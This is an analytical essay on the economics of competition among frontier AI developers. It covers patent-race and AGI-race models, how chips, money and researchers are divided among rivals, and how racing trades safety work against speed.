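Laboratory experiments disagree too. Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired people in a series of patent races and found that players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when trailing, much as Harris and Vickers predicted. An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model directly and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened.

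The AI record contradicts the strongest prediction, that laggards give up. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot all kept building stronger models while they were behind, and each came close to the leaders at some point. They evidently believed they could catch up. Meta could also pay for its research out of a large advertising business, which the economic models leave out. To test the subtler prediction, that leaders and evenly matched rivals work hardest, we would need to know how much computing each developer used for research as its position changed, which scores and release dates don't show.

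### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to combine the ways competition encourages and discourages innovation. Its model has two kinds of industry, one where the leading firms are level and one where a single firm is ahead of the rest.

Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns a profit of 20 and a trailing firm earns nothing. Two level firms earn 8 each if competition is weak, but only 2 each if it is fierce, because they undercut each other's prices.

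| | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm's gain from pulling ahead | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| Trailing firm's gain from drawing level | 8 − 0 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Fierce competition makes it more valuable for a firm to pull ahead of a level rival and less valuable for a laggard to catch up. Because level firms then try harder to pull ahead, they don't stay level for long, and more industries end up with a leader and discouraged followers. As competition increases from a low level, innovation therefore rises, peaks and then falls, forming an inverted U. Aghion and colleagues found the same shape in the patents that British firms took out in the United States. Griffith and Van Reenen review the theoretical and empirical work that followed in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*.

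Earlier evidence for the curve was less robust. Gilbert describes a 1985 study by Richard Levin and colleagues in which innovation peaked when the four largest firms had 50–60% of sales. The relationship lost most of its statistical significance once they allowed for how much technological opportunity each industry had and how easily firms could protect their inventions. Three developers had about four fifths of the market on OpenRouter in early 2026. The 1985 curve would therefore put AI on the concentrated side of the peak, where more competition means more innovation, but the loss of significance makes the curve a poor guide to any single industry.

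Gilbert uses dishwashers to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether competition speeds up innovation. American dishwasher patents stayed at about 80 a year until 1985, then rose to about 300 a year by 2004. The number of manufacturers rose over the same period, but European firms were also bringing in new ideas and the technology was changing, so we can't tell from these figures whether competition caused the increase. The acceleration of AI after April 2024 is hard to explain for the same reason, because new rivals and reasoning models arrived together.

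The inverted-U model predicts that fiercer competition will leave fewer industries in which the top firms are level. That looks wrong for AI so far, since the leading developers were closer together in mid-2026 than a year or two earlier. The methods for building frontier models may spread too quickly for any developer to pull ahead. If so, competition may keep the pressure on the leaders without producing the discouraged followers whose reduced research lowers innovation in the model when competition is intense. A sudden price cut by one developer would be a sharper test. The model predicts that developers level with the leader would then put more into research and those well behind would put in less.

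### When the prize is dangerous

Unlike models of patent races, in which the invention harms nobody, models of AI races include a chance that the invention goes catastrophically wrong for everyone, including the winner. Developers then have to trade safety against speed, as in a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry's total investment in speed rises. For example, two firms with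 50 units each that put half into speed would invest 50 units in total, while five firms with 20 units each that put in 80% would invest 80.

The number of firms also has a critical value, above which their expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the mathematics of investment timing, and calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

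The prediction that fragmentation speeds up development depends on a fixed pool of resources. In practice, a new competitor may bring money, chips and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, so these additions would speed up development further. But fragmentation could also slow development if a frontier training run needs a large share of the industry's chips. Five companies with a fifth of the chips each could then all be slower than one company with all of them, however little they spend on safety. One test of the model is whether, after a merger or an exit that leaves total resources unchanged, the remaining developers move some resources from speed to safety.

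One of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about numbers a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has *N* developers choose how few restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful and more dangerous, and the risk to everybody depends only on the least cautious developer. When all of them are equally powerful, the benefit to one of loosening its restrictions slightly is proportional to

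$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

This is 0.25 with two competitors, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. In a larger field, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. If the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, developers are most reckless when there are two of them and become safer as more enter, although a single developer would be safer still. Polborn's developers don't have a budget to divide, and each one considers all the danger that its own recklessness creates for itself. The model is about restrictions, not the pace of research, but it shows that adding competitors doesn't always make a race worse.

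Competition can delay development as well as speed it up. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each start an uncertain, irreversible research project. In one type of outcome, the fear of being beaten makes one of them start early. In another, both wait longer than a single firm would. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers who don't know whether their products are safe and can each launch now or spend a period testing. If the first to launch gains a lasting share of the market, both may launch too early. But if the two products are alike and testing is unreliable, a developer can learn more by letting its rival go first, and then too few launch.

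In Choi and colleagues' model, developers launch too early when the technology is least likely to be unsafe, wait for each other when the risk is higher, and don't launch at all when it is higher still. Frontier developers have behaved much more like the first case. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, launched new models on the same day in February 2026. The economic model covers only the launch of finished products, so it predicts how often developers release them, not how fast capabilities improve.

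### Gan's race to superhuman AI

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed model of speed. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of *N* developers picks a *research share* *x*, the part of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) that goes to building stronger models. Safety research takes a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. A developer that picks *x* finishes the takeoff period after *T*(*x*) months. If γ is the rate at which research capacity grows, then

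$$e^{\gamma T(x)} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(e^{18\gamma} - 1\right)$$

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year, which gives a growth rate γ of about 0.058 a month. At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens it to only 22.1 months, because research compute has diminishing returns and because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

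Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. Write *H*(*x*) for the cumulative hazard, the total risk that builds up during the takeoff period when every developer picks *x*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Let τ be the number of months saved per unit of extra research share, and define

$$V(x) = \frac{H'(x)}{\tau(x)}$$

Gan calls *V* the value of a month: the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. (It has nothing to do with the prize *V* in Loury's model.)

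A developer that survives has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Its chance of winning, *p*, depends on how its arrival date compares with those of its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any one of them by *e*^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards being early. With a monthly discount rate *r*, developer *n*'s expected payoff is

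$$U_n = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} H(x_m)\right)\, e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, the second is the cost of waiting, and the third is what the developer stands to earn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A small increase in one developer's research share then has three effects:

- It adds *H*′/*N* to the hazard, because each developer accounts for one *N*th of the total.
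- It saves τ months of waiting, worth *r*τ.
- It improves the odds of winning the prize. When all the developers are level, this is worth κτ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything at stake.

The developer stops speeding up when the added hazard cancels the two gains. Setting them equal and multiplying by *N*/τ gives

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The right-hand side is the hurdle that the safety benefit of a month's delay must clear before a developer accepts the delay. If one rule sets the same research share for all, nobody gains a head start, and the industry weighs the whole hazard against the cost of waiting. The hurdle is then just *r*. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Gan also analyses, sets no such limit on speed.)

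For three developers, with *r* = 0.25% a month, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the hurdle is

$$3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.75\% + 7.5\% = 8.25\%$$

Three racing developers therefore turn down a month's delay unless it removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require. Repeating the calculation for other numbers, with Π = 3*B* throughout, gives:

| | Common rule | Two developers | Three | Four | Five |
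|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle, % a month | 0.25 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Research share | 0.06% | 11% | 50% | 95% (the maximum) | 95% |
| Takeoff period, months | 69 | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

In this model, most of the slowdown comes from eliminating the race rather than reducing the number of competitors. Going from four developers to three adds about three months, from three to two adds ten, and adopting a common rule adds another 41. A lone developer would also take 69 months, because with *N* = 1 the racing formula gives the same hurdle as a common rule.

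Gan removes the race's two distortions one at a time to see which matters. If the prize went to a developer at random, three developers would put 0.33% of their compute into research and take 55 months. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard its own research adds, they would put in 3.1% and take about 37 months. The share reaches 50% only with both distortions, because ignoring two thirds of the hazard magnifies every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

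### What the takeoff numbers depend on

The 18 months for three developers and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into research, and chooses κ to produce that share. The figures for other numbers of developers follow from the model, but they illustrate this scenario and don't estimate what real companies would do. The takeoff period is also at least partly in the future, so nobody can check the model against release dates since 2024.

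One parameter in Gan's model, κ, can be compared with sales data. With κ at 7.5% a month, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply a factor of about 15 for a year's lead on OpenRouter, or a κ of roughly 23% a month. Gan finds that doubling κ pushes three developers to the maximum research share, while halving it stretches the takeoff period to 29.4 months. But OpenRouter data measure current sales, and the prize in Gan's model is lasting leadership. If customers switch that readily, the lasting prize may be small. The speed of the race depends only on the product of κ and the prize share π, so tripling κ and cutting π to a third would leave the race unchanged.

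The 69-month takeoff period under a common rule is sensitive to the discount rate. The rate used, 0.25% a month or about 3% a year, is low for companies this risky. At 1.5% a month, or about 18% a year, the takeoff period would fall to between 37 and 55 months. The 69-month figure also requires developers to cut research to 0.06% of their compute. They still finish in under six years because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime, so 0.06% of it eventually exceeds all the compute they started with. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, with a takeoff period of 30 months.

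Danger is the only reason any developer in this model slows down. Without it, *V* would be zero, and every developer would choose the maximum research share whether it had rivals or not. If safety research couldn't reduce the danger, a delay would only prolong the exposure, and nobody would slow down. Competition speeds up AI in this model by overriding caution that developers would otherwise show, so rivals would make no difference by this route if developers would never have held back. The relevant evidence is therefore whether developers who are well ahead use less of their compute for research or try to extend their lead.

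The effect of adding competitors depends on a less obvious assumption. In the calculations above, the industry's total hazard stays the same at any given research share, so each developer is responsible for a smaller part of it as others join. This weakens everyone's reason to be careful. The alternative is that each developer's research is dangerous in its own right, and that a fourth developer adds its own hazard without diluting the others'. Gan works this case out too, with each developer's hazard fixed at the three-developer level:

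$$V = 3r + 3\kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\pi$$

The discounting term no longer grows with *N*, and the contest term peaks at three developers:

| | Two developers | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle if total hazard is fixed, % a month | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Hurdle if each developer's hazard is fixed, % a month | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Under the second assumption, two developers and five would race at the same speed, slightly more slowly than three. Total danger still rises with each new developer in Gan's calculations, because more developers could cause a catastrophe. The second assumption seems more natural for a catastrophe such as losing control of a model, since a new company's training runs don't make OpenAI's any safer. Gan's claim that more developers race faster is therefore much less secure than the claim that several developers race faster than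 a common rule would allow.

Compute in the model also grows at the same rate however many developers compete. If rivalry attracts investment, the model understates the effect of rivalry. If developers bid for the same scarce chips, the model may overstate it, because each new developer in the model has a full supply of its own. Each developer also chooses a fixed research share, whereas the two companies in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh adjust their speed as they go.

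### If everyone published everything

In Gan's model, the race disappears without any rule if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. Faster research by one developer then brings forward everyone's arrival date, so it can't win a head start and the prize no longer rewards speed. Its research also moves every developer's frontier towards the danger, so the developer takes into account the full hazard it adds. Both parts of the racing hurdle disappear, leaving *V* = *r*, the same condition as under a common rule. With three developers, the takeoff would lengthen from 18 months to 69 months.

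Gan calls this an ideal form of open source and lists several ways real publication falls short of it. A delay before release restores some of the head start, research kept private restores some of the race, and foreign competitors can use the findings too. The open-weight developers of 2026 are far from the ideal. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and weights don't include the experiments that led to the model.

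The result also omits the main way publication could speed up research. In Gan's model, the shared frontier moves at a rate set by the developers' *average* research effort, so three developers that pool all their findings advance no faster than one would alone at the same research share. In practice, pooling findings would keep each developer from repeating the others' experiments, which is the waste that Gilbert describes in industries without exclusive rights. If this prevents enough duplication, open publication could make the frontier advance faster even while weakening each developer's motive to race.

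## Whether rivals add money, chips and researchers or divide them

Real competition falls somewhere between Gan's model, where every new developer has a full supply of compute, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a newcomer takes its resources from the other developers. Rivals attract new money, but nobody can build a chip factory or train an experienced researcher in a few months, so in the short run developers compete for much the same chips, electricity and people.

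### The cost of splitting the chips

Suppose that three developers share a fixed stock of chips equally. The largest model any of them can train is then a third of the size, measured in training compute, that one developer with the whole stock could manage. If the largest training run grows by a factor *g* each year, the split sets it back by

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if three developers split the chips equally, each would reach a given level of training compute about eight months (0.68 years) later than a single developer with all of them. Rivalry would have to triple the stock of chips to remove that delay.

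The result depends on the growth rate, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Some of that growth, a factor of 1.4 a year, has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, and developers could reach that limit around 2027. Without lengthening runs further, fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold.

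| Growth per year | What has grown at that rate | Setback from a three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | Training compute, top of the interval | 7.4 months |
| 5× | Training compute, central estimate | 8.2 months |
| 4× | Training compute, bottom of the interval; also OpenAI's total computing power | 9.5 months |
| 3.6× | Training compute without longer runs | 10.4 months |
| 3× | The world's stock of AI chips in 2025 | 12 months |
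| 2.5× | AI computing power sold each quarter | 14.4 months |

The lower rows will matter more if developers come to use most of the world's AI chips. Their computing power could then grow only as fast as the total stock of chips, and dividing that stock among rivals would delay them by a year or more.

Losing eight months of growth in compute would set the frontier back by less than eight months of progress, because much of that progress comes from sources other than larger training runs. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the setback would be almost 10 points if larger training runs accounted for all progress. Grok 4 still has the largest known training run, but it never led the ECI.

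The setback also happens only once, so rivals can make it up if competition makes the stock of chips grow faster. If the stock grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, each of three developers would need 3.8 years to reach the level a single developer would have had by then. For rivals to have caught up between Claude 3's release in March 2024 and December 2026, competition must have raised the yearly growth factor by about half, for example from 2.7 to 4.

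### Who uses the chips

The actual division is less equal than in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
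| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

One company with all 6.1 million chips could have trained a model 3.5 times as large as OpenAI could. At fivefold annual growth, an increase of that size takes about nine months.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI only 10–15%. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, or systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A frontier developer could therefore expand by outbidding companies outside this group instead of its frontier rivals. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while its rivals were also expanding quickly.

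This bidding did make chips more expensive. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. At the higher price, a developer with a fixed budget would get 23% fewer chip-hours, which would set it back about two months if its computing power were growing fivefold a year. Two months is probably a better estimate of how much the leading developers have slowed each other so far than the eight months from an equal split. Even two months may be too high, since a single developer serving all the same customers would also have pushed up prices.

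Developers will run out of room to expand if they keep growing at current rates. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

Developers can also rent chips to each other, so a weaker developer's chips can still end up being used by a leader. By May 2026 Anthropic, which was ahead of xAI on most tests, had agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first large data centre. The data centre has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, charges $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

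Developers use only about half of their chips to develop new models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers.

Competition for customers can shift chips from research to serving requests. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given quality of output on OpenRouter falls by about 70% a year because new models arrive, not because developers cut the prices of old ones. A single seller could have kept prices higher and served fewer requests, leaving more chips for research. But it would also have had fewer paying customers, so the advantage might not have lasted.

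### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for a large part of the hardware. They spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. At the growth rate of 70% a year that Epoch AI reports, they would have spent around $150 billion in 2023 and $425 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about $100 billion more than they had planned. Their forecasts for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so not all of this spending is on AI.

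The break-even condition is hard to meet. If three developers had shared the 2026 spending equally, rivalry would have broken even only if the four companies would have spent about $245 billion without it. They spent roughly that much in 2024, before most of the growth in AI revenue.

Investors have put very large sums into challengers. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, then the largest ever for a private company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026. It raised another $117.6 billion before fees in its November share sale. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its own sale in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), but it also has to fund rockets and satellites.

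Some of Anthropic's money came from its competitors and suppliers. It sold $26 billion of the new shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and three other chip companies (Anthropic, 2026). Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it also rents chips to Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic grows. A chip supplier has another reason to support several developers, because a single dominant customer could negotiate lower prices.

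Lenders also backed a challenger. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion construction programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of that sum to loans of $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

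Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit developers in the near term. The Information has described capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing up to $50 billion and total investment by 2030 approaching $7 trillion. The two views are partly about different periods. Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a lack of money wasn't holding it back that autumn. But Fitzgerald reports that the four big cloud companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

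Investors don't always reward a developer for outspending its rivals. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline.

More money doesn't immediately produce more chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs around $38 billion up front. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the first year or so, a new rival's money may therefore raise prices more than supply. After that, higher prices and long-term orders give suppliers a reason to build more.

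### Spending because of rivals, and spending because of customers

Executives have sometimes said that they were spending to keep up. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in an internal email that the company was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Bloomberg that a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the same month that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Pichai didn't name a rival, and a company can also underinvest by having too little capacity for its customers.

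By October 2026 executives mostly explained their spending by pointing to customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and predicted that the company's cloud business would grow more than 40% a year. Executives have good reason to give investors this explanation, since spending to meet orders is easier to defend than spending out of fear.

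Sales figures for 2026 support the view that a company with no rivals could also have justified heavy spending on compute. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that demand for model output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only three- to fourfold. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

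Customer demand explains much less of the spending in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic began that year with combined annualised revenue of $2.1 billion and ended it with $6.5 billion, while the four cloud companies spent about $250 billion. Some of that money went to the cloud companies' other businesses, and some was a bet on future demand, which a monopolist might also have made. But fear of falling behind probably had its largest effect on spending in those early years, when current sales justified so little of it.

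Competition also means that a developer short of chips can lose customers to rivals. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that outages at Anthropic were driving some business customers to competitors. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, those customers would have had to wait or do without. A developer with rivals therefore has more reason to buy chips before it needs them, even if every chip ends up serving paying customers. This makes it impossible to divide spending on chips neatly into a part due to demand and a part due to rivals.

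Research spending is more closely tied to rivalry. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to automate its own AI research, according to Mowshowitz. It had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. The warning is direct evidence that the company presents research speed as necessary to its survival, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have committed less without rivals, because a share prospectus has to list risks to the business.

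### Paying for the same experiment several times

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments rather than final training runs. Its competitors must have repeated some of those experiments, especially the failed ones, which companies rarely publish. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the overlap is.

The harm from this depends on how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a developer with a third of the chips works at 58% of the speed of one with all of them. If three such developers make exactly the same discoveries, the frontier also moves at 58% of the single developer's speed. If their discoveries are all different and they learn everything from each other, it moves at 173% of that speed, because each developer's first chips are more productive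 than its last.

The three developers match the single one if each can use about 37% of what the other two achieve, on top of its own results. They may reach that share easily, since methods spread through publications, products and staff who change jobs. But the calculation assumes that research has diminishing returns because one organisation can't keep using more chips effectively. If returns diminish because good ideas are running out for everyone, three organisations would face the same shortage, and dividing resources among them would bring no such gain.

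Zhang and colleagues estimate that only between a seventh and a quarter of investment in model versions adds to the total value of the versions on sale. The rest replaces value that newer releases have destroyed. The replacements are usually better models, so spending that looks like a loss to investors may still have advanced the frontier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest less than would be best for society, because the benefits customers get from new models without paying for them exceed the sales developers take from one another.

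### The market for researchers

Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and that summer Zuckerberg set out to hire a new research team from rival companies. According to Epoch AI, he offered top researchers enormous pay packages and delivered soup to some of them in person. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. A year later, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that top engineers could get offers in the eight or nine figures and that Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

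Developers can afford high pay for researchers. Epoch AI calculates that revenue per employee is roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. A hundred pay packages of $100 million each would cost about a quarter as much as a one-gigawatt data centre, so high pay takes little away from the budget for chips.

A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not increase the number of researchers in the field. The move can even slow progress at the frontier for a while, because it breaks up a team at a leading company and the researcher needs time to become productive at the new one. The clearest effect of the hiring contest was to help a follower catch up. Meta closed most of its gap to the leader within a year, though it was also buying far more compute.

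High pay speeds up frontier progress more directly if it draws people from universities, finance or other parts of the software industry. Headcount has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold a year at Anthropic, so both are recruiting far more people than they could take from each other. However, most new recruits have no experience training a frontier model, and they can get it at only a few companies. More such companies should increase the number of people with that experience over several years, even if those who already have it are spread more thinly at first.

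Computing power has grown faster than staff at both companies, so each researcher has more chips every year. That helps explain why employers will pay so much for people who can use them well. If AI systems take over more of the research, as Anthropic intends, the shortage of experienced people will matter less and the division of chips will matter more.

### One leader with everything, or one leader with no reason to hurry

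A single well-funded leader would arguably have gone faster, because it could have used the chips and people that went to its rivals. With the computing power of all five large developers at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have trained far larger models. It could also have shared every result internally and put the best researchers on the same projects. During the year when GPT-4 was the best model, other companies were buying huge numbers of chips without producing a better one, while OpenAI ended 2023 with the equivalent of only about 100,000 H100s.

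But OpenAI could not have gotten most of those chips. Google and Meta paid for theirs with advertising revenue, and they wanted their own models. Without competition, they might have bought fewer chips or used more of them for search and social media. If OpenAI had faced no rivals, it would have had more customers and investors and paid less for chips, but it would not have had the money that Google and Meta spent.

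The opposite case is that OpenAI would have spent less if nobody had threatened its lead. For more than a year after GPT-4, it released no model with a higher ECI score. That is what one would expect from a company under little pressure, but also from one that was short of chips or working on something that took a long time. OpenAI released the first reasoning models six months after Claude 3, too soon for them to have been only a response to it.

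Investment figures for the period don't show a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when GPT-4 had no equal, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. So investment could surge without close competition at the frontier. But the surge began from a much smaller base and followed the release of ChatGPT, which showed how many people wanted such products. It also included spending by companies trying to catch up with OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much would be invested if the leader had no rivals.

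OpenAI's own expansion is a slightly better test. Its data centres' power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts. Since large data centres take about two years to build, OpenAI and its partners probably planned some of the capacity that opened in 2025 while GPT-4 was still the best model. If a year in the lead had made them complacent, growth should have slowed in 2025, but it didn't. However, they could have added to their plans after Claude 3 appeared, since chips can be installed in existing buildings within months. Google had also announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, so they may have expected competition even while GPT-4 led.

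## Whether competition moves effort from safety work to capability

Competition can also change how a developer uses the chips and staff it already has. Frontier developers all do some safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to make them behave as intended, and guarding the weights against theft. This work takes chips, skilled researchers and time that could go into building a stronger model instead.

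A developer that holds a model back for another month of tests bears all the losses from the delay. If the tests prevent a disaster, everyone benefits, including rivals that did no testing. Each developer therefore has a reason to do less safety work than it would like the whole industry to do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective action problem and points out that OpenAI anticipated it. In its charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and help it instead, if that project comes close to AGI first.

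Some safety work also improves the product. Training on human feedback began largely as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass audience. Business customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data, so developers also compete on reliability. Competition mainly threatens the safety work that customers don't notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

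### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal statement of the problem, before large language models existed. It models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on choosing a lower safety level.

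Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

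$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the calculated safety level exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. Below that cap, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Because all *n* teams make the same cut, each still wins one race in *n*, and none gains an advantage from the extra danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

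| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because the leader can then work out how far it can cut safety and still win. In a model where all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The smaller its lead, the more risk it has to take to stay ahead.

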